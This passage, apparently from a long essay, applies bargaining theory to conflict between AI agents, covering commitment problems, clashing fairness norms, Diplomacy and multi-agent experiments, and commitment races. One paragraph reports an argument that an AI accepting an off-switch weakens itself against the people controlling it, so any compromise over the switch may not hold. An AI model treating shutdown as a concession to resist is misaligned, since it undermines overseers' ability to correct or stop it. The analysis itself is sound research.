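B expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from this war. If the two instead split both blocks 70–30 in A's favour, A would get 1.4 and B 0.6, so both would do better. But A knows that next year B could take 0.8 of the block after promising to take only 0.3. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon judges that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

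Better information doesn't solve this problem, and can make war start sooner. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions, but became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what it faced.

Making A milder doesn't help much either. If A weighs the cost of fighting at 0.3, an attack now is worth 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. But the value to A of fighting next year falls to zero, so B can leave it nothing then, and peace is worth only 1. A still gains 0.1 by attacking. The cost of fighting cancels out because it lowers the value of war now and the value of peace later by the same amount. A keeps the peace only if it weighs the cost at more than 0.4, and then it gets none of next year's block. In Fearon's version, with an endless series of periods, the cost doesn't cancel completely,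 but its effect is small. If the agents value each period at 0.9 times the one before, the declining side's cost is multiplied by 0.01 in the condition for war.

### Promises and threats that others can believe

B's disposition matters more. Suppose B's developer has trained it to keep its promises even when it would gain by breaking them, and A can verify this. B can then offer the 70–30 split of both blocks, and A will accept it. This is probably the clearest case in which a trained disposition would prevent a war between fully informed, rational agents.

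Verification is essential, because a B that intends to break its word would make the same offer. Let r be the probability A assigns to B keeping its word. If B breaks the 70–30 agreement in the second year, A ends up with 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The agreement is worth 1.4r + 0.9(1 − r) to A, which is better than attacking only if r is above 0.8. B can lower this threshold by giving A more this year. If B hands over all of this year's block and promises 0.4 of next year's, A gets 1.4 if B keeps its word and 1.2 if it doesn't, so r need only be above 0.5. A larger promise lowers the threshold further, but B would do worse than in a war if it promised more than half of next year's block. Even if B promises half, r must be above a third, so A will still attack an honest B if r is only 0.3.

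Stubbornness in A could also prevent conflict. Suppose B knows that next year A will fight rather than accept less than 0.35. B would expect 0.6 from that fight, so it does better to let A have 0.35 and keep 0.65. Waiting is now worth up to 1.35 to A, so A no longer needs to attack. Fearon argues more generally that the declining side would have no reason for a preventive war if it could commit to resisting later demands. A developer who trained A to be accommodating in every dispute would remove this protection and might make an early attack more likely.

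How much restraint B needs depends on the size of the shift. Fighting next year is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B, so B could leave A as much as 0.4 and do no worse than by fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to A. War breaks out in the example because B sets next year's terms and takes as much as it can. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, an attack now would be worth 1.5 to A. B would rather fight next year than leave A more than 0.3, so peace would be worth at most 1.3 to A. War would then break out no matter who set the terms, unless A could rely on B to keep a promise that had become worse for B than fighting.

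Powell generalises this result. Agents that cannot bind themselves will fight if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that are a source of power, such as high ground. AI agents might have many disputes of this kind, since computing power can be used to build more capable agents. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute with the people who control it, so a compromise over the switch may not last.

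A rising agent can also give away some of its future strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory often let their rivals make compensating gains. B could transfer hardware to A or accept a limit on its own growth. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for a similar reason. A gradual rise is less dangerous than a sudden one because the two sides can adjust their bargain during it, but AI capabilities may sometimes increase suddenly.

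### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares another commitment problem to that of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A and B then each need at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 of the block to refrain from attacking, which no division can give them both.

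Whether a stable division exists also depends on how costly the agents consider fighting. If training led both agents to weigh the cost of fighting at 0.2, neither would attack if it received at least 0.45, so any division that gave A between 0.45 and 0.55 would be stable. In general, no division is stable if the advantage of striking first, here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough between states to rule out every stable deal, and thinks it more often makes war more likely by narrowing the range of stable deals. A cyberattack that could disable a rival within seconds might offer a greater advantage than mobilising an army did in 1914.

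### Stakes that cannot be split

Suppose A and B dispute which of them will be the sole administrator of a network. The position is worth 1, and a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Whichever agent is awarded the position, the other gets nothing and would rather fight, so neither award prevents a fight.

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually get around the problem by having the winner pay the loser, taking turns, or linking the dispute to another one. When states reject such arrangements, it is usually because of their domestic politics. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would be king of Spain, and probably nobody proposed that the candidates take turns on the throne. AI agents have no voters or national myths, but a developer could train one to refuse any compromise over some goods.

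Even a stake that cannot be split can be settled by lottery. If A and B toss a coin for the position, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from a fight with the same odds. Powell uses this argument to show that indivisibility never removes every deal that both sides prefer to war. War is itself a lottery, but it also brings losses, so both sides can always do better with a lottery at the same odds that avoids those losses. This also holds for agents that like risk so much that no division of a block satisfies both, because each would still rather toss a coin for the whole block than fight for it at the same odds.

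If A loses the toss, it gets nothing by honouring the result and 0.4 by fighting, so it fights. B foresees this and has no reason to agree to the lottery. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and compares it to a contract dispute. Both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but arbitration achieves little if the loser can still go to court. Agents would avoid this problem if they could hand control of the network to a device that carries out the result, or if each knew the other had been trained to honour lotteries.

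### How far AI agents could remove these causes

The most optimistic view is that advanced AIs could stop being separate parties. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, suggests that they could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the numbers that represent how much they value each outcome. Clifton describes a similar idea in which the parties build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. In the two-year example, the successor would control both blocks, so no separate B could break its promise in the second year.

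Each side would still have to check what the successor would do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, another forum post, replies that future AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by reading each other's brain scans. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that AI systems lacked the transparency and the ability to make commitments that the pair's own proposal requires. They also warned that separately trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance.

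Clifton argues that early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they can do both, making a successor transparent may take so long that an AI attempting it falls behind. Some obstacles could persist at any level of ability, because the only way to find out how willing a very complex system is to fight might be to simulate it, which would take a lot of computation.

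Clifton notes that perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate these causes of war, but that a small improvement in credibility might encourage agents to commit to carrying out more threats. Developers therefore can't assume that making agents more credible will always make conflict less likely.

While these problems remain unsolved, training affects the risk of war through how much an agent minds fighting, what it believes, and whether others can rely on its promises and threats. An agent taught to negotiate politely, with none of these changed, would fight just as often. But this conclusion depends on one side naming the terms and the other being able only to accept or fight, as in nearly all these examples. If A and B can both name terms, each may be willing to settle for less, but they may have no way to tell which of them should give way.

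## Many equilibria: how incompatible fairness norms produce conflict

If A and B can both propose terms, they may fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other would lose by fighting. This can happen when they play strategies from different equilibria. Game theorists call the way players settle on one of several equilibria "equilibrium selection". Agents can use ideas about fairness to select one, but this only works if their ideas agree.

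### Every exact division is an equilibrium

In 1953 the mathematician John Nash introduced what theorists now call the Nash demand game. A and B simultaneously name their shares. If the shares total more than 1, they fight, and each has an expected payoff of 0.4.

Any two demands that add up to exactly 1 and give each agent at least 0.4 are an equilibrium. Crawford (2013) explains in *Behavioural Economics* that a player that lowers its demand gives something up for nothing, and a player that raises it causes a disagreement. So 0.5 and 0.5 is an equilibrium, and so is 0.42 and 0.58.

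The game also has equilibria in which the agents sometimes fight. Suppose each agent demands 0.55 with probability two thirds and 0.45 otherwise. A demand for 0.45 always succeeds, so its payoff is 0.45. A demand for 0.55 succeeds a third of the time and otherwise leads to a fight, so its average payoff is also 0.45. No other demand does better, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy. They fight whenever both demand 0.55, which happens four times in nine.

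Real negotiators make offers and counter-offers instead of one blind demand. Crawford argues that this changes little if each side loses almost nothing by waiting until a deadline, because the outcome then depends only on the lowest share each will accept by that deadline. If the two minimums add up to more than the whole, the sides won't agree however long they talk. Rubinstein's model has a single solution because players lose by delaying and neither can commit to a minimum.

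Nash tried to narrow the equilibria down to one. He argued that if the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, we should expect his bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. For A and B, this is an even split.

But suppose A is a little stronger and would win a fight with probability 0.55. A fight is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and peace saves 0.2. Nash's solution divides this saving equally, so A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. A rule of equal shares would give each 0.5. If A's developer trained it to follow Nash's solution and B's developer trained it to follow equal shares, they demand 0.55 and 0.5, which total 1.05, so they fight and both get less than either rule would have given them.

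Each agent here follows a norm, a rule that picks one of the efficient outcomes. Their demands are incompatible, meaning that they add up to more than there is to divide and both agents are committed to fight if refused. If the developers had chosen the opposite norms, A would have demanded 0.5 and B 0.45, which would have left 0.05 unclaimed but avoided a fight.

### Repeated disputes and the folk theorem

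There are even more equilibria when the same agents meet repeatedly. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough and the game has no fixed end, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages, and each threatens a long punishment if the other departs from it.

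*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this with an asymmetric game of Chicken. Each player either gives way or holds firm, and both do worst if neither gives way. If only A gives way, A gets −1.5 and B gets 2. If only B gives way, A gets 5 and B gets −1. B can limit A to −1.5 by always holding firm, because A's best reply is to give way. A can limit B to −1 by doing the same.

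One seemingly fair plan is to take turns giving way, which earns A an average of 1.75 and B 0.5. Another is to equalise their average payoffs at about 0.9 each, which requires A to give way twelve times for every seven times B does. B might argue for even more, because it can hurt A more than A can hurt it.

Suppose A's developer trained it to take turns and B's developer trained it to equalise payoffs. Over 38 rounds, A expects B to give way 19 times, but B plans to do so only 14 times. Soon both hold firm in the same round. Each treats this as a breach of the plan and punishes the other by continuing to hold firm. The threat of this punishment was meant to prevent conflict, but carrying it out produces the worst outcome round after round. Each agent's strategy would have worked well with a partner from its own developer.

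Agents that share a fairness norm may still come into conflict. Clifton points out that many pairs of strategies can be optimal by the same measure of welfare. For example, two agents might both have learned to take turns, but each might expect the other to give way first. Clifton therefore expects that if two teams each train a population of agents until its behaviour is stable and fair, the populations will probably be playing different equilibria.

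Agents that keep learning might escape such a deadlock, as the players in Kalai and Lehrer's model eventually would. But each would prefer the other to adapt first, and both lose out in every round they wait.

### Greatest total against equal shares

The game Bach or Stravinsky shows the clash in a simpler form. Two players want to go to the same concert but choose separately, and both get nothing if they choose differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the two concerts have unequal payoffs. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

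| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are efficient equilibria. Under a norm of greatest total benefit, the players would choose Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. Under a norm of equal shares, they would choose Stravinsky. Nash's norm is to maximize the product of the players' payoffs, which is 4 for either concert. If they can toss a coin that both can see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5 and the product rises to 4.5, so under Nash's norm they would toss the coin.

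If A follows the greatest-total norm and B follows equal shares, each chooses the concert it prefers, Bach for A and Stravinsky for B, and both get nothing. If they exchange norms, each chooses the other's favourite and they still get nothing, so the conflict doesn't depend on stubbornness. Training an agent to concede can prevent a fight over how to divide a block of computing power, where two low demands are compatible, but it doesn't help when the agents must choose the same plan and both concede.

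Norms do exclude some equilibria. Suppose one outcome gave A 15 and B 10, and the other gave A 1 and B 11. B prefers the second, but no impartial norm, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would select it. Its total is 12 instead of 25, and its worse-off player gets 1 instead of 10. Developers could therefore prevent the most one-sided demands by restricting their agents to impartial norms.

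That would still leave several norms with reasonable arguments behind them. Maximising total benefit requires comparing how much A and B each value an outcome, which many theorists doubt is possible. Nash's solution avoids this comparison, but under it, having more to share can leave an agent worse off. Stastny and colleagues compare four such rules, and each lacks at least one property theorists have thought desirable.

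### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people often solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. In an informal survey described by the American Economic Association, Schelling asked students where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a time or place. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station.

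A focal point can also settle a conflict of interest. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts Schelling's example of two army commanders who must each decide where to halt. They may settle on an obvious line, such as a river, even if it leaves one army with less land, because the disadvantaged commander expects the other to insist on it and has no better place to propose.

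Agents with different fairness norms could still agree in a symmetric game. If the concerts gave the players payoffs of 3 and 2, or 2 and 3, then under every impartial norm they should toss a coin that both can see. But they need such a coin, or some way to communicate. Isoni and colleagues report a 1993 experiment on a symmetric game of this type in which pairs who could not communicate coordinated poorly, and reached one particular player's favourite equilibrium only 19 per cent of the time. When that player could send a single non-binding message, the figure rose to 96 per cent.

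Even a very small conflict of interest can weaken a focal point. In a 2008 experiment, people chose between options labelled X and Y. When both options paid everyone $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two people picked at random would agree 64 per cent of the time. When each option paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, the expected rate of agreement was 38 per cent, lower than the 50 per cent they would have reached by each tossing a coin.

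In another experiment, two players could win £10 only by pooling four aces, and each demanded a share without knowing the other's demand. When each had contributed two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one player had contributed three aces and the other had contributed one, only about half asked for £5, as some treated the aces as a reason for a 3:1 split. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50. Having a second possible basis for dividing the money made demands less predictable, though many of the players it influenced asked for less.

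### Rival standards in the laboratory

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the economist Alvin Roth and several collaborators studied bargaining between people who could talk but had more than one standard of fairness to choose from. Pairs bargained anonymously through computer terminals over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, which was typically $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they had not agreed by the deadline, both got nothing. Each player could win only one prize, so more tickets were always better, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

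One fair division is 50 tickets each. Another equalises expected winnings by giving the player with the $5 prize 80 tickets and the other player 20, so that each expects $4. In Nash's theory, the players should divide the tickets equally whatever the size of the prizes.

According to Crawford, almost all pairs split the tickets equally when each player knew only their own prize. When both prizes were known, the player with the smaller prize often asked for more than half the tickets and got them. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, give figures from an earlier version of the experiment with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. Among pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received an average of 34.6 more tickets than the other, where equal winnings would have required 50 more. Results also varied much more among these pairs than among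 those who knew only their own prizes.

Another experiment paid the prizes in chips, which players later exchanged for money. Players always knew the value of their own chips, but not always the value of their partner's. When they knew only how many chips their partner could win, they still agreed to divide the tickets close to equally, although this information was strategically equivalent to knowing a money prize. The researchers attributed the difference between the effects of chips and money to what each means outside the laboratory. If that is right, the players brought their norms with them, and the structure of the game did not determine which norm they used.

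Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied who knew both prizes and whether that was public knowledge, across eight conditions. Agreements stayed near 50–50 when the player with the $5 prize did not know both prizes. When that player did know both, agreements moved more than halfway towards equal winnings. When only the player with the $20 prize knew both, that player usually kept quiet about it. Many of the players with the $5 prize suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for 50–50, the only standard that both players could apply.

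In the three experiments, 8 to 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the condition. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one norm, or when they were unsure what their partner knew.

The demand game can produce failures at a similar rate. Suppose the player with the $5 prize asks for either 80 or 50 tickets, and the other asks for either 50 or 20. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the player with the $5 prize asks for 80 with probability 3/5, and the other asks for 50 with probability 3/8. They fail to agree when both make the higher demand, which happens 22.5 per cent of the time. Roth proposed a similar explanation in 1985. Crawford notes that it came close to the observed rates, but that a larger experiment later showed it could not fully explain how they varied.

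Rival norms do not always cause conflict. In an experiment by Nydegger and Owen that Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs sat face to face and divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. They could have taken 30 chips each, but all ten pairs gave 40 to the first player and 20 to the second, so both earned 40 cents. Roth and Malouf thought that meeting face to face might explain why the pairs agreed so uniformly.

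The experiments involved people bargaining over small sums, so they are only indirect evidence about highly capable AI agents. Some players may also have refused deals out of resentment, which the lottery design does not rule out. Still, up to a third of pairs failed to agree, even though each player knew that the other wanted more tickets and that failure would leave them both with nothing.

### Separate conventions in Diplomacy

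Self-play means testing an agent with partners it was trained with, and cross-play means testing it with partners trained separately. An agent for the board game Diplomacy provided an early example of how much the results can differ. In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe. They move at the same time and need temporary allies to make progress, but they can't talk in the "no-press" version. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a team at Facebook described DORA, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

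In a two-player version, DORA's average score over 26 games against top human players was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. This version is zero-sum, so an agent doesn't need to share its opponent's conventions.

In the seven-player game, equally good agents would average about 14.3 per cent each. DORA and SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, each scored below that when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11 per cent and SearchBot only 1.1 per cent, so DORA's low score does not show that it was simply the weaker agent.

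The researchers also trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random starting point. When a single copy of one DORA played six copies of the other, it scored 7.5 per cent. With the roles swapped, the score was 3.2 per cent. A difference in skill can't explain why both scores were so far below an equal share of 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs had converged on different equilibria. To support an ally's attack in Diplomacy, a player must name exactly the move the ally makes, so it helps if players share habits about who attacks and who supports.

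Starting from networks trained on human games produced an agent with more compatible habits, which scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), used human play to constrain the training as well.

The Diplomacy results show that training can determine which conventions an agent learns, even when nobody chose them. They don't show conflict that leaves every player worse off, which is impossible when players compete for a fixed total score. The conventions are also about how to coordinate an attack, not what is fair.

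### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of fairness norms more directly, using four two-player games. Two of them have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the Coin Game, each player has a colour and moves around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin it collects and loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Both do best over time by collecting only coins of their own colour.

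The other two games are bargaining problems. One is a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. The other is a modified Coin Game in which some coins can only be collected by both players together, and others by one player alone. The players earn the most in total by always collecting the joint coins, but this benefits one of them more. A more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a coin of its own without being punished.

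The researchers trained agents in two ways. In the first, called LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns, but is given no explicit norm. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which each agent learns one policy that cooperates according to a chosen norm and another that punishes, and switches to punishment when it detects a violation. Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised total payoff, while others also gave weight to equality.

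The researchers scored each pair of agents under every fairness norm in the experiment, on a scale from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best result by that norm, and took the highest score. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, a pair therefore scores 1 for choosing the same concert, whichever it is, and 0 for choosing different ones. The researchers could not use a single norm because they were studying what happens when agents disagree about fairness.

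Separately trained agents usually cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when both agents had the same norm, and much lower when their norms differed. LOLA agents could clash even though no developer had given them different norms. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, some LOLA pairs had settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different pairs could choose different concerts when they played each other.

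The table gives the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game. Rows show one player's norm and columns the other's. It matters which player has which norm because the game favours one player.

| | Greatest total | Equality | Either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either norm | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players held different norms, the result was near-total failure if the disadvantaged player believed in equality and its partner was committed to the greatest total (0.12), but almost no loss if the norms were swapped (0.92). The likely reason is that a disadvantaged player who believes in equality takes coins that its partner regards as stolen, and the partner punishes it. A disadvantaged player committed to the greatest total never takes those coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny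 and colleagues found that agents in this game sometimes mistook a different norm for cheating and punished it.

This is an early result from small neural networks in very simple games. The agents knew each other's payoffs, and the tit-for-tat agents could not revise their norms after training. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, some agents trained for the greatest total learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them makes sense in a test of what happens when norms differ, but the experiment therefore can't show how often developers would produce clashing norms. Almost all the LOLA agents in the modified Coin Game favoured fairly equal outcomes, so the experiment found little extra failure when it labelled some of them as followers of the greatest-total norm.

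### Flexible agents and the risk of exploitation

A more capable agent might notice that its partner was following a different norm and adjust. Stastny and colleagues built a simple version, which they call a norm-adaptive policy. The agent starts with one norm from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following another norm on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no norm on the list.

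The last row and column of the table show the effect of flexibility. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the player committed to the greatest total became flexible, and to 0.69 when its partner did instead. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no norm in common.

But a flexible agent can end up with the norm that is worse for it. If A accepts either norm in the Bach or Stravinsky game and B accepts only equal shares, they settle on Stravinsky and A gets 2. If B is flexible and A accepts only the greatest total, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both are flexible, they should end up at each concert about half the time, so A averages roughly 3 and B roughly 1.5. The developers are therefore playing Chicken when they choose how to train their agents. Each does best with a rigid agent if the other's is flexible and with a flexible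 agent if the other's is rigid, but both get nothing if both agents are rigid.

Better design can't eliminate this trade-off. Suppose A's strategy belongs to the equilibrium that gives A 4 and B 1, and B's belongs to the one that gives each of them 2. A can't average more than 2 against B's strategy, because the best response to it yields 2. Likewise, B can't average more than 1 against A's strategy. However good their procedure for resolving the disagreement, they get at most 2 and 1, a total of 3, when they would have got 5 in total by both following A's norm or 4 by both following B's. An agent that does better than this against partners with other norms must have left its own equilibrium, and a partner can exploit that.

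The bound is a best case, and agents that keep punishing each other can do much worse. A developer could therefore gain a lot by making an agent somewhat flexible, without making it accept every norm. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent could favour the norms its partner is most likely to hold, or that agents could discuss which principles to use. Their method relies on a list of norms written in advance by the developers, and it doesn't address disagreements about facts, such as who would win a fight.

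## Whether better reasoning makes demands compatible

An agent far more capable than those in Stastny and colleagues' experiments would foresee a clash over fairness norms and might find a way to avoid it. Suppose A and B compete for 100 units of computing power, and a fight would leave each with the equivalent of 20. Each demands a share, and they fight if the demands total more than 100. Any division that gives both more than 20 is better for both than fighting, so the question is whether good reasoning would lead them to the same division.

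### Principles that select one equilibrium

Nash thought a theory of rational play should make a single prediction, which the players could work out for themselves and would have no reason to depart from. Van Damme points out in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) that this only makes sense if the theory selects one equilibrium in every game, and many games have several.

Nash's bargaining solution is one candidate. Nash proved in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* lists. The outcome must be efficient, and two sides in identical positions must do equally well, a condition called symmetry. The outcome must also stay the same if one side's payoffs are measured on a different scale, or if some unchosen options become unavailable.

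The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops the last condition and gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In A and B's dispute, both rules give 50–50. But suppose B has no use for more than 50 units. The most A could gain over fighting is then 60, by taking 80 and leaving B with 20, and the most B could gain is 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum gain, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. Nash's solution stays at 50–50, because the limit on B removed only divisions that Nash's rule had not chosen. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows Nash's, their demands total 110 and they fight.

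Neither agent has reasoned badly. Both rules satisfy symmetry, but philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires even that. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive assumption that doesn't follow from rationality. *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract* offers a way to derive symmetry without moral assumptions. If that derivation works, it rules out asymmetric rules, but A and B would still have to choose between these two.

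The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) devised a procedure meant to select one equilibrium in any game. It relies partly on risk dominance. The risk-dominant equilibrium is, roughly, the safer choice when players are unsure which of two equilibria to expect. In a game with two players and two options each, every equilibrium is scored by multiplying the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

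An even split risk-dominates a 60–40 split in A's favour because the product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone is larger. Starting from the even split, A would lose 30 by demanding 60, because they would fight, and B would lose 10 by demanding only 40, so the product is 300. Starting from 60–40, A would lose 10 by demanding only 50, and B would lose 20 by demanding 50, so the product is 200.

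If the only possible divisions were 60–40 and 40–60, however, the products would be equal, so risk dominance would not favour either. A theory that treats the agents alike could then recommend only the equilibrium in which each demands 60 half the time, and they would fight one time in four.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked risk dominance below payoff dominance, the principle that players should choose an equilibrium that is better for all of them. Van Damme finds their arguments for that ranking unconvincing. Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality has to make it part of the definition. Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. In any case, payoff dominance would not help A and B choose between efficient divisions, because any that is better for one is worse for the other.

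Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance from individual reasoning alone, for two-player games with two options. In their model, each player observes the payoffs with a slight error. When the observed payoffs are extreme, one option is best whatever the other player does. Knowing this makes the same option best when the observed payoffs are slightly less extreme, and repeating the reasoning extends the result to every case in which that option is risk-dominant.

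With more than two players, the argument from slight errors can favor a different choice from the risk-dominant one. Suppose three agents each choose between a safe payoff of 0.35 and a joint project that pays each of them 1 if all three join and nothing otherwise. Joining is risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, but the argument from slight errors implies that each agent should take the safe payoff.

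Developers could prevent these clashes by training every agent to follow the same principle. But the agents would then agree because of their training, and better reasoning alone would not have led them to agree.

### Commitment races

Agents may also settle on their demands before they have thought very far. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences. They give in to threats they believe, unless they fear that giving in will invite more threats. If A binds itself to demanding 60 out of 100 and B finds out before making its own commitment, B does best to accept 40. Each agent therefore wants to commit early. The exact time at which each agent commits matters less than which one learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to choose.

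Agents that hurry have less time to think, and two of them may commit without knowing about each other. In the post's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers any demand above the Nash solution bullying, while the other considers any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution bullying. When they meet years later, they go to war.

An obvious objection is that a highly intelligent agent wouldn't make such a foolish commitment. The post replies that the incentive to commit early pushes agents to do so before they are wise enough to see the danger. It also argues that human experience may be a poor guide, since people can rarely bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code. The post presents disastrous commitments as a possibility that deserves more attention, not as the most likely outcome.

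*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally claimed that a superintelligence could resist this pressure by not simulating its counterpart until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The paper still claims that its proposed method could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into a disaster.

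Another common proposal is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones just often enough to remove the incentive to make them. If B demands 60, A accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time and otherwise fights. B then averages just under 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half.

This works well if B takes A's policy into account when it chooses its demand. But B may have committed to demanding 60 without considering A's policy, just as A adopted the policy without considering B's demand. In that case, they fight slightly more than a quarter of the time. That is much better than fighting every time, as they would if A always refused, but their demands are still incompatible. B could also use the same method to punish A for demanding 50, if B thought a 60–40 division in its own favour was fair.

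### Why flexibility can be costly

Agents that can read each other's commitments seem able to avoid conflict easily, since one can adapt to the other. DiGiovanni examines this with two agents, A and B. Each chooses a program, a procedure that can take the other's program into account before it makes demands. The agents have no private information and can make fully credible commitments, so two of the usual causes of war are absent.

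Suppose B waits until A has registered its program on a server that both trust, then reads the program and chooses a compatible demand. This prevents a fight, but it gives A a reason to add a clause that demands more if B looked before committing. If B looked, it probably did so to adapt, so A can expect it to give way. If A can't write such a clause, it can monitor the server and lock in a high demand as soon as B has looked.

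B therefore has to choose between a bad but certain deal and a gamble. If it looks, A demands 60 and B gets 40. If it commits to 50 without looking, it gets 50 when A has asked for half or less, and 20 otherwise. The gamble is better for B if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to have asked for half or less. If A's clause demanded 75 instead, looking would get B only 25, and B would do better to commit without looking if it thought that likelihood was above one sixth. So A has a reason to keep the clause's demand low, but B can't check how low it is without looking.

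A may also prefer not to look at B's commitments. If B knows that A is ignoring them, B can't expect to influence A by committing to a high demand. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might ignore the other's commitments while it prepares a more sophisticated program, but warns that this is risky because the other agent might do the same.

Alternatively, B could commit without looking but choose a program that backs down. The program would demand 50, then drop to 40 if that was incompatible with A's demand. But A's program can read B's, so A can include a clause that demands 60 from programs that back down and 50 from all others. B then gets 40 with the flexible program but would have gotten 50 with a rigid one. If B expects such a clause and is willing to risk a fight, it will choose the rigid program. A faces the same choice, and if both choose rigid programs, their demands may be incompatible.

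Some fallbacks are designed to avoid this problem. For example, an agent could agree to renegotiate only with counterparts that had not raised their demands to exploit its willingness to renegotiate. Some safe Pareto improvements rely on this idea. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

Neither kind of flexibility guarantees compatible demands, because an agent may decline to use it. A sufficiently cautious B, however, would look and accept 40. DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation. In a market with many agents, if A penalised every agent that looked, agents might soon stop looking.

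### Choosing a demand blindly

If neither agent looks at the other's choice first, each has to choose a demand based on what it expects from the other. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that such cases require no special kind of rationality. In his view, other agents' choices are uncertain facts about the world, like natural disasters, and an agent can only assign them probabilities.

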